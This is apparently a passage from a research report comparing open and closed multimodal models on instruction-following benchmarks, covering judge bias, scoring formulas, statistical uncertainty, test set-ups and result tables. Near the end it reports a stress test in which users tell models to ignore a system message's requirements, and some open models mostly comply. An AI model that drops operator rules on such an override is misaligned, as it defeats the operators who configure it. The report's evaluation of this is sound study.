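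Agreement can also be much lower outside tests of this kind. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with several kinds of media, compared a Gemini judge with people on 1,499 outputs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.41, which implies that they agreed on roughly 70% of outputs, since chance agreement was near 50%. Gemini models produced more of the outputs than any other family, and the developers could not rule out that the judge favored them.

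A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with random sampling on. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 3% of constraints, GPT-5.2 without reasoning on 9%, and the small open model Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. With sampling off, reordering or reformatting the judge's prompt changed 3% to 11% of verdicts. A fair comparison therefore needs the same judge version, prompt and settings for every model being scored.

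The developer of a closed judge can also withdraw it, after which nobody can repeat the test. Large open models were already close substitutes in 2024. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had judges choose the better of two text answers and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4o matched people in 85.7% of cases on average, and the open Llama 3.1 405B in 84.5%. The difficulty of the pairs mattered far more than the choice between these two judges. GPT-4o matched people on 97.5% of ordinary pairs but only 84.5% of pairs designed to mislead the judge. A judge's accuracy on easy answers is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on borderline ones.

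The best protection against uneven judge errors is to have people label a sample of answers from each tested model and compare the judge's errors across models. With 89% overall agreement, the errors would be harmless if they were spread evenly, but if most were violations missed in one model's answers, they would inflate that model's score.

### From single verdicts to a score

Once every constraint has a verdict, there are two main ways to combine them. The constraint pass rate is the share of all constraints that the answers met. The instruction pass rate is the share of instructions in which the answer met every constraint. With *p_{i,c}* equal to 1 if the answer to instruction *i* meets constraint *c* and 0 if it doesn't, and with *k_i* constraints in instruction *i*,

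$$\text{constraint pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{k_i} p_{i,c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i}$$

$$\text{instruction pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{c=1}^{k_i} p_{i,c}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a single failure fails the instruction.

Names for accuracy measures vary between benchmarks. For the text-only IFEval, "instruction-level" accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, and "prompt-level" accuracy is the share of requests met in full. *MM-IFEval-Pro* uses a third measure, the average share of constraints met per request, so each constraint counts for more in a request with few constraints than in one with many.

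If failures are independent, a model's chance of meeting all *k* constraints is its pass rate per constraint to the power *k*. A closed model that meets 87% of constraints would then meet all five constraints 50% of the time, and an open model that meets 75% would do so 24% of the time, so the gap grows from 12 points to 26.

| Constraints per instruction | Closed model passes (%) | Open model passes (%) | Gap (points) |
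|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 56.3 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 42.2 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| 8 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 22.8 |
| 12 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 15.6 |

The gap shrinks again in the last rows because both models fail most prompts, but the ratio of their scores keeps growing, from 1.2 with one constraint to almost 6 with twelve. A test builder could get a gap of 12, 26 or 16 points from the same two models by changing the number of constraints in the instructions.

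The figures in the example are close to real results. In *VCIFBench*, GPT-5.4 met 87.2% of constraints and passed 52.0% of instructions, while the open Qwen3-VL-8B met 74.9% and passed 27.1%. Both passed slightly more instructions than the five-constraint row predicts. One likely reason is that when a model follows the wrong branch of an instruction, it tends to break several constraints at once, which leaves more of its other answers without any failure.

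The prediction is less accurate for instructions with many constraints. If each of the ten models tested in *VCIFBench* met every constraint independently at its own average rate, together they would pass about 57% of instructions with two constraints and 14% of those with eight. They actually passed 57.1% and 7.5%. Constraints that interfere with each other could explain the shortfall at eight, but *VCIFBench* warns against reading much into this result because only 12 instructions have eight constraints. The ten models gave 120 answers to those instructions, and 9 passed.

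Which rate to use depends on what happens to a faulty answer. If a program rejects the whole answer after one mistake, the instruction pass rate matters most. If a person edits the answer, the number of mistakes matters more. In *VCIFBench*, 75% of GPT-5.4's failed answers broke only one constraint, compared with 54% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. An editor would therefore have less to repair in GPT-5.4's failures, a difference the instruction pass rate doesn't show.

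### When a difference is too small to mean anything

A test set is a sample of the requests somebody could have written. Another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different score even if the model stayed the same. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-4o scored 44% on Ding and colleagues' 100 perception-level questions, and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 43%. The standard error of GPT-4o's score is the square root of 0.44 × 0.56 / 100, or about 5 points, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 34% to 54%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 7 points, so a one-point gap is too small to show which model is better.

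Larger gaps measured on larger tests are easier to distinguish from chance. The 25-point difference in instruction pass rate between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B was measured on 306 instructions and is more than six times its standard error. But a tester would need about 800 questions for each model to distinguish a 5-point gap from zero at two standard errors, with pass rates near 50%.

Constraints in the same instruction are not independent, since a rambling answer may break both a word limit and a sentence limit. Treating all 1,500 of MM-IFEval's compose-level constraints as independent observations would therefore make the constraint pass rate look more precise than it is. One remedy is to calculate the share of constraints met in each of the 300 instructions and estimate the uncertainty from the variation among those shares.

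Testers can get much more from the same questions by comparing the models item by item. Some questions are so easy that both models pass, and others so hard that both fail. Those questions add variation to each score but can't show which model is better. In a paired comparison, only the questions on which the models differ matter. If model A alone passes *b* questions and model B alone passes *c*, then

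$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If model A passes 54 of 100 questions and model B passes 44, treating the scores as separate samples gives a 10-point difference with a standard error of 7 points, which could easily be luck. But if both models passed the same 40 questions, then A alone passed 14 and B alone passed 4. Comparing the models question by question lowers the standard error to about 4 points. The difference is 2.4 times the standard error, which is hard to attribute to luck. This comparison helps less when the models pass very different questions, and it requires item-by-item results for both models, not just their published averages.

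A standard error doesn't account for a judge's bias. More questions make the score more precise, but a judge that misses a quarter of one model's violations will keep doing so on the new questions.

### Right answers marked wrong

Poor instruction following can also lower scores on tests not meant to measure it. An ordinary visual benchmark may ask for the value of a bar in a chart and tell the model to put the number after the word "Answer:". A program then compares the number after that word with the correct one. If the model reads the chart correctly but writes the value in a full sentence, the program finds no number there and counts an error. *MM-IFEval-Pro* describes failures of this kind in general benchmarks.

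Marking correct answers wrong because of their format can widen the measured gap between models. Suppose two models each read 80% of charts correctly, but one follows the answer format 98% of the time and the other 90%. If reading and formatting errors are independent, the models will score 78% and 72%, a 6-point difference on a chart-reading benchmark even though they read charts equally well.

In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) score content and compliance separately, as Wang and colleagues do, but also combine the two scores. They take existing visual questions and add a requirement in the system message. In one example, a model correctly identified an orange but gave only two of the four coordinates the JSON format required.

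Their joint score gives credit for correct content only if the answer also meets the constraint:

$$\mathrm{JSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i \geq 0.8]\, p_i$$

Here *p_i* is the judge's score for correctness and *c_i* its score for compliance, both from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 if compliance is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. When the user's request was compatible with the system message, the open Qwen3-VL-32B scored 46.2 for content and 29.7 on the joint measure, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.4 and 40.9. Broken constraints therefore lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 16.5 points and GPT-5.4's by 7.5, which widened the gap between them from about 2 points to about 11.

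GPT-5-Mini judged the responses and may have favored GPT-5.4. Yeo and Kim had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore nine of the models, but they accept that some bias may remain. Their requirements, which include personas and rules about the picture's content, are also more demanding than those of ordinary benchmarks, so the loss in an ordinary test should be smaller.

Training results in *MM-IFEval-Pro* suggest that wrongly formatted answers can have very little effect on general benchmark scores. After training on constraints, including how to wrap a numerical answer, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 62.6 to 64.0 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. The paper attributes such gains partly to answers that are easier to extract. But the model's average over nine general benchmarks rose by only 0.3 points. InternVL3.5-8B improved by 23 points on *MM-IFEval-Pro*, yet its general average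 fell by 0.2. If many of its correct answers had been marked wrong for their format before training, that average should have gone up.

A tester can measure the size of this effect on any benchmark by collecting the answers that the program marked wrong and having a person or a second model check them for the correct value. If many more of the open model's rejected answers contain the correct value than the closed model's, part of the apparent gap in visual ability is a gap in instruction following.

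## Choosing the models and running them under the same conditions

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers. If open models score lower than closed ones, something else must differ, such as their size, age or training, or how they were tested. A tester can remove differences in testing by running every model the same way, but not by comparing scores from separate papers, even when the papers use the same benchmark.

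### Same model, same test, different score

Ding and colleagues scored the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B at 39.7 on MM-IFEval in April 2025. He and colleagues reported 50.2 for it on the same test in January 2026. *VISA*, a paper on generating training data (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, August 2026), reported 56.1 for InternVL3.5-8B, but *MM-IFEval-Pro* reported 47.1 a month later. Two scores for Qwen3-VL-8B differ by just as much.

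| Model | Source | Compose-level | Perception-level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | Ding and colleagues | 45.9 | 21.0 | 39.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | He and colleagues | not given | not given | 50.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Zeng and colleagues | 61.8 | 39.0 | 56.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | *MM-IFEval-Pro* | 51.6 | 34.0 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | *VCIFBench* | 75.2 | 47.0 | 68.2 |
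| Qwen3-VL-8B | *MM-IFEval-Pro* | 61.3 | 51.0 | 58.7 |

These differences of 9 to 10.5 points are large compared with the gap that people use the benchmark to measure. In Ding and colleagues' results, GPT-4o scored 64.6, about 14 points above the best open model. Qwen3-VL-8B is either almost 4 points ahead of that GPT-4o score or 6 points behind it, depending on which paper Qwen3-VL-8B's score comes from.

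The discrepancy can also exceed the effect of training. Ding and colleagues raised LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's score from 39.7 to 49.3 with preference tuning, but He and colleagues report 50.2 for the same model without additional training. A gain measured within one paper can still be real if the same set-up produced both scores.

### What could have caused it

Where the papers report both levels, the compose-level questions account for most of the difference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the compose-level scores differ by 14 points, while the perception-level scores differ by 4 in the other direction. Only the compose-level scores depend heavily on a judge model. On the text-only IFEval, which uses no judge, LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B scored 50.7 in one paper and 51.8 in the other. The judge is therefore probably the main cause of the difference.

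None of the five papers states which judge version scored MM-IFEval, so this remains a guess. A newer version of the same judge might not explain the difference. In Qian and colleagues' comparison of judges, two releases of GPT-4o differed by only about a point, but GPT-4o-mini gave scores 5 to 10 points lower. Switching to a different judge model could therefore explain most of a 10-point difference.

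Other differences between the papers could also explain the difference in scores. Zeng and colleagues ran InternVL3.5-8B with thinking mode off, so the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. *MM-IFEval-Pro* doesn't give the mode. If a model's reasoning is included in the text being scored, the text can exceed a word limit that the answer alone meets. *MM-IFEval-Pro* also specifies the Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B, while *VCIFBench* gives only the general name, so the two papers may have tested different models. He and colleagues report a single number without saying how they averaged it. If it covers only compose-level questions, it should be compared with 45.9, which reduces the difference to about 4 points.

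Using the same software doesn't guarantee that models run under the same conditions. Both Ding and colleagues and He and colleagues used a toolkit that Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *VLMEvalKit*, describe as supporting more than 200 models and 80 benchmarks. Each model can have its own code for building prompts, which may treat some benchmarks differently, so two models can receive different wording for the same question. The toolkit also changes over time, and neither group reports the version it used.

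He and colleagues report the same scores for LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B on four ordinary visual tests as the earlier paper, to the decimal. If they reran those tests, the match is good evidence that the set-ups were identical, but they may have copied the published numbers.

Someone who has the saved answers from both runs could easily find the cause by scoring both sets with the same judge. If the difference between the scores disappeared, the original judges must have differed. If it remained, the answers themselves differed, and the tester could generate them again while changing one setting at a time.

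### Settings that change the answers

Turning thinking on or off can change how well a model follows instructions, so neither setting is neutral. Zeng and colleagues turned it off for every model to avoid mixing the effect of their training data with that of longer reasoning. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned it on wherever a model supported it. They found that more reasoning usually made models follow text instructions more consistently, especially GPT-5-mini, but made Qwen3-32B less consistent. Comparing a closed model that thinks with an open one that doesn't therefore mixes the effect of thinking with the other differences between the models. It is best to run both modes where possible and report the extra computation that thinking requires.

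Dong and colleagues used each model's official default system prompt, or none if it had no default. This is reasonable for testing models as their developers deliver them, but it can't remove hidden instructions that a closed service adds. They also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so that others could reproduce the answers. With random sampling, the same model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

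Image settings also affect scores, and more detail doesn't always raise them. *VCIFBench* reran Qwen3-VL-8B on its video instructions at seven combinations of resolution and frame rate. The share of instructions passed ranged from 24.8% to 30.1%, with the best result at 720p and one frame every two seconds. Going up to 1080p and two frames per second used almost six times as many input tokens and lowered the pass rate to 26.1%. The average length of the answers also varied with the settings, from 164 to 269 words. A tester could easily mistake such a change for a difference in how well models obey length limits.

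*VCIFBench* gave all models one frame every two seconds at up to 1080p in its main comparison. MiniCPM-o-4.5 scored 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.1%. These settings were the best of those tested for MiniCPM-o-4.5, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.1% with its best settings, which would put it ahead. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Still, identical settings can favor one model, and picking each model's best settings after seeing the test scores favors whichever model was tested with the most settings. Choosing the settings on separate practice questions would be fairer.

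Some failures come from the service or the set-up. In *VCIFBench*, a safety filter blocked two Gemini answers and InternVL3.5-8B returned five empty ones, and all seven counted as failures. Counting them this way makes sense for a customer, who gets nothing usable in either case, but a tester should report them separately. InternVL3.5-8B passed only 5.6% of instructions, compared with 24.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Its answers mixed languages and sometimes ran on uncontrollably. A wrongly configured prompt format can produce similar output, so I would want that ruled out before attributing the problem to the model.

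### Size and date

*VCIFBench* compares three leading closed models, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, with seven open models of at most about 30 billion parameters. Each open model ran on one or two graphics cards, which may explain the size limit. Duan and colleagues' leaderboard from February 2025 already included much larger open models, with 73 and 78 billion parameters. The comparison is therefore useful to people with similar hardware, but it can't show how far the best open models trail the best closed ones.

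Closed developers often keep their models' sizes secret, so a tester usually can't match open and closed models by size. The effect of size is easier to see within an open family. In Ding and colleagues' results, Qwen2-VL scored 42.0 with 7 billion parameters and 50.8 with 72 billion, and InternVL2 scored 41.9 with 8 billion and 45.0 with 40 billion.

A newer release can make up for a large difference in size. InternVL2.5-8B scored 46.2 in the same table, slightly more than the older model with five times as many parameters. Dong and colleagues found a larger improvement on text between two Llama models of equal size. Llama 3.1 70B passed all ten variants of a request in 57.1% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 71.0%. Comparing this year's closed model with last year's open one therefore partly measures a year of progress.

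### Comparisons that are still fair

A tester can compare the best available open and closed models without matching their sizes. This shows what a buyer would give up by choosing an open model, but not why the models differ. The tester has to choose the models carefully, because a model's fame is a poor guide to its performance. In February 2025, five commercial models were among the top ten on Duan and colleagues' general visual leaderboard, but none of them was a GPT, Gemini or Claude model.

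Matching models by release date tests whether open developers were behind at a given moment. The comparison works best with models released within a few weeks of each other, and it should include the largest open models.

Matching by cost suits a firm with a fixed budget. If an answer costs *c* and passes with probability *p*, and the firm can detect failures and try again, the expected cost of a usable answer is

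$$\text{cost per usable answer} = \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose an open model costs $1 per thousand answers and passes 30% of the time, while a closed one costs $6 and passes 50%. A thousand passing answers would cost about $3.33 from the open model and $12 from the closed one. These estimates are too optimistic for requests that a model fails every time, and they assume that checking answers costs almost nothing.

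Repeated attempts can help a lot when a program can check the answers. Dong and colleagues had the small open model Qwen3-4B answer each text request three times and counted a pass if any answer met the requirements. By that measure, it was more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B was with one attempt. A comparison at equal cost should therefore allow the cheaper model more attempts.

### The same request in other words

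A model may pass a test item partly because the wording happens to suit it. Dong and colleagues tested this on 46 models using the IFEval prompts, so their results cover text only. They added nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added another requirement, and three changed a detail such as the word limit or put the same requirement into a different task.

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, and all ten versions in 78.4%. The paper's reported 18.3% drop comes from the last figure, so rewording alone does not account for it. Some drop is inevitable because passing four prompts is harder than passing one. The results show that models are inconsistent, but not that the reworded prompts were harder on average.

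The gap also depends on which prompt variants are used. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the study, trailed GPT-5 by 3.8 points on the original prompts, by 1.5 points when both models had to pass all four wordings, and by 7.4 points when they had to pass all ten versions.

Small changes to a number can also matter. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail. It is not known whether requests about images are equally sensitive, but a tester can find out by writing each instruction in three or four ways and reporting the average and spread of the scores.

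### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on the test questions, or on close copies, can score well without being better at following new instructions. Developers often check for leaked questions by searching for exact matches, which misses close copies. Dong and colleagues took further variants of IFEval's prompts, removed any that exactly matched their own test, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. The share of cases in which the model passed all ten versions of a prompt rose steadily to more than 45%, while training on a general instruction set slightly lowered it. They present training on variants as a way to make models more reliable, but the result also shows how much near-copies could inflate a score.

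Training data made by the same process as the test can have a similar effect without any leak. After training on *MM-IFEval-Pro*'s companion data, InternVL3.5-8B gained 23 points on that benchmark but only 3 on MM-IFEval.

Test images can also appear in a model's training data. He and colleagues took some of the images for their data from LLaVA-Instruct-150k, a training set made for the original LLaVA, and then tested a later LLaVA model. That model may have been trained on some of the test images.

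Outsiders can sometimes search an open model's training data for test questions, if its developers have published the data, but they can't do this with a closed model. The best protection for both kinds of model is to write new questions after the models' release and compare scores on the new and old questions. If one model's score drops much more than the others' on new questions of equal difficulty, a likely reason is that the old questions leaked into its training data.

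### Closed models that change under the same name

The developer of a closed model can replace the model behind a name, or change its hidden instructions, without the customer noticing. Dated versions reduce this risk. Ding and colleagues list the August 6, 2024 version of GPT-4o but give no date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so readers can't tell whether they tested the October 22, 2024 version that Duan and colleagues list.

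Even a dated version of a closed model may not receive the same input every day. Willison found, for example, that GPT-5's hidden prompt includes the current date. A tester should run all models within a few days and save every answer. Repeating about 50 questions a month later can reveal a large change, but not a small one. The same precaution applies to a closed model used as a judge.

### A checklist

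- Give each model's full name, edition, size if known, and release date, plus the version date for closed models.
- Report the date of the test, thinking mode, decoding settings, system prompt, answer length limit, and image resolution or frame rate.
- Use the same software version and the same judge version for every model, and name both.
- State whether the comparison matches models by quality, cost or date, and include the largest open models unless cost rules them out.
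- Count blocked, empty and cut-off answers separately.
- Try several wordings, and include questions written after the models came out.
- Rerun at least one model with a published score. If the result is 10 points off, find out why before comparing any new score with an old one.

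## How large the measured gap is

In each of the seven comparisons below, published between 2024 and August 2026, the best closed model beat the best open one by 8 to 24 points. *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has about 1,500 instructions for more than 700 videos of up to ten minutes. *SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints, such as a required unit or method, to 2,527 science questions, though only 27.5% of the questions include an image. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests the related skill of learning a rule from pictures, such as the altered rules of a board game, and applying it to a new picture. VSysBench, by Yeo and Kim, puts requirements in the system message.

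| Date | Benchmark | Measure (%) | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MIA-Bench | Weighted points | GPT-4o, 88.6 | LLaVA-NeXT-110b, 79.8 | 8.7 |
| April 2025 | MM-IFEval | Average score | GPT-4o, 64.6 | Qwen2-VL-72B, 50.8 | 13.8 |
| May 2026 | MMCL-Bench | Tasks with every requirement met | GPT-5.4 thinking, 26.5 | Kimi K2.5 Thinking, 16.7 | 9.8 |
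| June 2026 | *VCIFBench* | Instruction pass rate | Gemini 3 Pro, 52.9 | MiniCPM-o-4.5, 29.4 | 23.5 |
| August 2026 | Video-IFBench | Instruction pass rate | Gemini 3 Pro, 54.5 | Qwen3.5-397B thinking, 46.1 | 8.4 |
| August 2026 | SciMIF | Instruction pass rate, average of five sciences | GPT-5.2, 65.7 | Qwen3.5-397B, 57.4 | 8.3 |
| August 2026 | VSysBench | Constraints met, cooperative user | GPT-5.4, 83.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B, 60.9 | 22.6 |

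Averaging the last column would make little sense, because MIA-Bench gives partial credit while most of the other tests fail an answer for one broken constraint. Differences in which open models were tested make the gaps even harder to compare. The two gaps above 20 points come from tests whose largest open models had about 30 and 38 billion parameters, while the two smallest come from tests that included Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion.

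The gap also varies within a single benchmark depending on which open model is compared, so a firm needs the figure for the model it can afford to run. On Video-IFBench, Gemini 3 Pro leads Qwen3.5-397B by 8.4 points. It leads Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model with at most 38 billion parameters, by 17 points. It leads the best of the four open models that *VCIFBench* also tested by 32.5 points.

### Up to 2025, mainly a gap in the form of the answer

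In 2024 only a few closed models were clearly ahead of open ones. On MIA-Bench, GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus scored well above the rest, but the open model LLaVA-NeXT-110b beat the other four closed models, one of them by less than half a point. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 70.6, below six open models, including Phi-3-vision, which Qian and colleagues list among the models with at most 8 billion parameters.

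GPT-4o's lead also varied by category. On reading text in images, the open CogVLM2 scored 87.2 to GPT-4o's 86.5, and on description InternVL-Chat-V1.5 came within 2 points. But even the best open model in each category trailed by about 8 points on length limits and on genre, and by almost 11 on mentioning or avoiding particular things. Open models apparently described pictures about as well as GPT-4o but were worse at writing the answer to order. (Math, with a gap of 9 points, doesn't fit this pattern.)

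MM-IFEval reported a much sharper contrast in April 2025. GPT-4o scored 18 points higher than Qwen2-VL-72B on output constraints (71.5 to 53.4) but about the same on perception. Among smaller models, the open Qwen2-VL-7B tied with GPT-4o-mini on perception, at 40, but trailed it by 28 points on output constraints.

The overall gap of 14 points may still be too large, because the ranking leaves out a strong open model. Ding and colleagues say that InternVL2.5-78B-MPO nearly equaled GPT-4o at following instructions on existing tests and did better on general visual questions. The largest InternVL2.5 model in their MM-IFEval ranking has only 26 billion parameters, so the ranking doesn't show how far the 78-billion-parameter version was behind GPT-4o.

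Similar scores on the existing tests were weak evidence of similar ability. Ding and colleagues say these tests were saturated, with nearly all models scoring above 80%, and could no longer separate good models from very good ones. When they ran MIA-Bench themselves, five of six small open models scored above 80. InternVL2.5-8B scored 88.5, almost the same as GPT-4o's top score of 88.6 in 2024, but on MM-IFEval it trailed GPT-4o by 18 points.

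Newer small models haven't scored higher on MIA-Bench. *MM-IFEval-Pro* reports 84.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 82.1 for InternVL3.5-8B, both below the score of the older InternVL2.5-8B. A different version of the judge could explain this. On a saturated test, changing the judge can shift scores by a few points, which can be more than the remaining difference between the models.

### In 2026, a gap in content as well

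*VCIFBench* compared newer models on short videos. In the table below, "all met" is the instruction pass rate and "constraints" is the constraint pass rate. The last column gives the share of failed answers that broke only one constraint.

| Model | All met | Constraints | Format | Content | Style | Structure | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 52.9 | 86.6 | 91.4 | 71.0 | 95.1 | 92.9 | 75.7 |
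| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 52.0 | 87.2 | 92.5 | 70.8 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 51.6 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 70.1 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 66.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 29.4 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 55.0 | 83.0 | 72.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.1 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 57.3 | 85.3 | 76.8 | 53.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 26.8 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 56.8 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 52.7 |
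| InternVL3.5-14B | 24.8 | 68.9 | 78.7 | 51.0 | 73.2 | 69.6 | 43.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 24.5 | 71.6 | 82.0 | 52.4 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.6 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 49.4 | 22.5 |

The three closed models passed nearly the same share of instructions, and six of the seven open models scored within 5 points of one another. Chance could explain the order within each group, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups.

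The open models scored lower on every kind of constraint. The published percentages imply that the test contains 639 constraints on format, 431 on content, 306 on style and 168 on structure. Qwen3-VL-8B broke 189 more of them than GPT-5.4: 71 on format, 58 on content, 31 on structure and 29 on style. Format therefore accounts for a little over a third of the difference.

Content was the hardest dimension for every model, and the best closed model led the best open one by 14 points on it. The near-tie on perception in MM-IFEval is consistent with this gap, because those questions each have one correct answer. A model that recognizes everything in a video can still fail a content constraint, which may require it to pick the right events, fit them into a summary and leave out something the user has excluded.

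Tolerating one mistake per answer would hardly reduce the gap. Gemini 3 Pro broke at most one constraint in 88.6% of the instructions and Qwen3-VL-8B in 66.3%, still a gap of 22 points. When Gemini and GPT-5.4 failed, they typically overran a word limit, broke a JSON or CSV rule, or left out a visual detail, while the rest of the answer was sound.

The models differed most on instructions with two branches, such as the one about the plant. In the 26 items with swapped branches, Gemini 3 Pro usually chose correctly in both orders, while Qwen3-VL-8B and MiniCPM-o-4.5 rarely did. Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in both orders in 15 items and MiniCPM-o-4.5 in 19, which is worse than chance. Always choosing the first branch can't explain these results, because it would produce one right choice in every item. The two models may have answered both branches at once, as InternVL3.5-8B sometimes did.

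### What a much larger open model changes

Video-IFBench also contains instructions with branches. Its results show where Qwen3.5-397B, the best open model in the test, still falls behind. An answer passes only if it carries out the right task and meets every constraint.

| Type of instruction | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Qwen3.5-397B thinking (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, 1 to 15 constraints | 52.3 | 48.5 | 3.8 |
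| Several tasks | 58.8 | 52.8 | 6.0 |
| Choice among branches | 59.2 | 44.9 | 14.3 |
| Branches within branches | 46.0 | 28.2 | 17.8 |

On instructions with a single task, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B met almost the same share of constraints, 79.6% and 79.4%. When these instructions had nine or more constraints, the two models were still fairly close. Gemini 3 Pro passed 46.9% of the instructions and Qwen3.5-397B passed 42.5%, whereas the much smaller open model Qwen3-Omni-30B passed 3.5%.

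Most of the remaining gap arises where the model must work out from the video which task to do. Liu and colleagues wrote such instructions by taking facts from a video, such as somebody pouring water, and making false versions of them as conditions for the wrong branches. A model that misreads the fact does the wrong task and fails, even if it formats the answer well. The position of the true condition also mattered. In a subset with three conditions and an "else" branch, Qwen3.5-397B did the right task 76.5% of the time when the true condition came first and 52.9% when it came third. The closed Gemini 3 Flash fell from 66.7% to 54.9%.

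This is nearly the reverse of the results from April 2025, when open and closed models were even on perception and the gap was in following output constraints. The comparison can't prove a reversal, because one test uses images and the other video, but it suggests that the largest open models no longer have much more trouble than closed ones with the form of an answer.

Qwen3.5-397B's strong result depends on thinking mode. With thinking off, it passed 30.4% of all instructions instead of 46.1%, which would widen the gap to 24 points. Thinking didn't help every open model. InternVL3.5-241B scored 22.7% without it and 22.3% with it.

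The judge may also have favored Qwen models. Qwen3.5-397B itself, with thinking off, judged whether responses met the constraints that no program could check. Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring with another judge and found consistent trends, but the second judge was a smaller Qwen3.5 model, so the check can't rule out a bias toward Qwen models. A rerun with a Gemini or GPT judge would be more informative.

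GPT-5.4 passed only 30.0%, less than several open models, but limits on OpenAI's service restricted it to 50 frames per video. The videos last about four minutes on average, so it received roughly one frame every five seconds, while Gemini received one per second. On *VCIFBench*, where the videos were shorter and every model received frames at the same rate, GPT-5.4 did as well as Gemini 3 Pro.

In science, Qwen3.5-397B came second to GPT-5.2 among the eleven models that Shen and colleagues tested. It scored 57.4, ahead of Grok-4-Fast (53.0), Gemini 3.1 Pro (50.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (47.4). GPT-5.2 led it by 16 points in biology and by 5 to 7 points in chemistry, geography, materials science and physics. Most of the questions have no image, so these results are closer to those of a text test than the others in the table are.

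The small open model InternVL3.5-8B scored 51.4 on SciMIF, slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Video-IFBench, it passed 16.0% of instructions, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 54.5%. A comparison based on only one of these tests could therefore suggest either that a small open model has caught up with Google's models or that it is far behind them.

### Rules from an operator and rules from a picture

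Yeo and Kim also tested what happens when a customer tells the model to ignore the requirements in a company's system message. GPT-5.4 still met 83.3% of them, almost as many as with a cooperative customer. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 60.9% to 8.4%, and the best open model under these conditions, InternVL3.5-8B, met 19.9%.

That 63-point gap measures which of two incompatible instructions a model follows, not whether it can meet a requirement. An open model that obeys the customer instead of the system message has still followed an instruction. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the larger models followed the system message less often, at 19.1% for the 2-billion-parameter version, 17.3% for the 8-billion and 8.4% for the 32-billion. The gap matters for a shop assistant that must return JSON whatever the customer types, but someone who writes all the instructions can ignore it.

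With cooperative users, the gap was wider for requirements tied to the picture. On the joint measure of correct content and compliance, GPT-5.4 scored 40.0 on visual constraints and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 22.2. That is a gap of 18 points, compared with 11 over all categories. GPT-4o, the leading closed model of 2024, met 52.5% of all constraints, fewer than the open Qwen3-VL-8B, which met 55.1%.

MMCL-Bench is the only one of the seven comparisons that includes a Kimi model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 solved 17 of the 102 tasks, and GPT-5.4 in thinking mode solved 27. With so few tasks, a lead of ten could be luck. GPT-5.4 solved six more of the tasks where the pictures set out a system of rules, and five more of those where the model had to discover a pattern from examples. Kimi solved one more of the tasks that involved following a procedure, such as an assembly manual.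 Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 20, about as many as Kimi.

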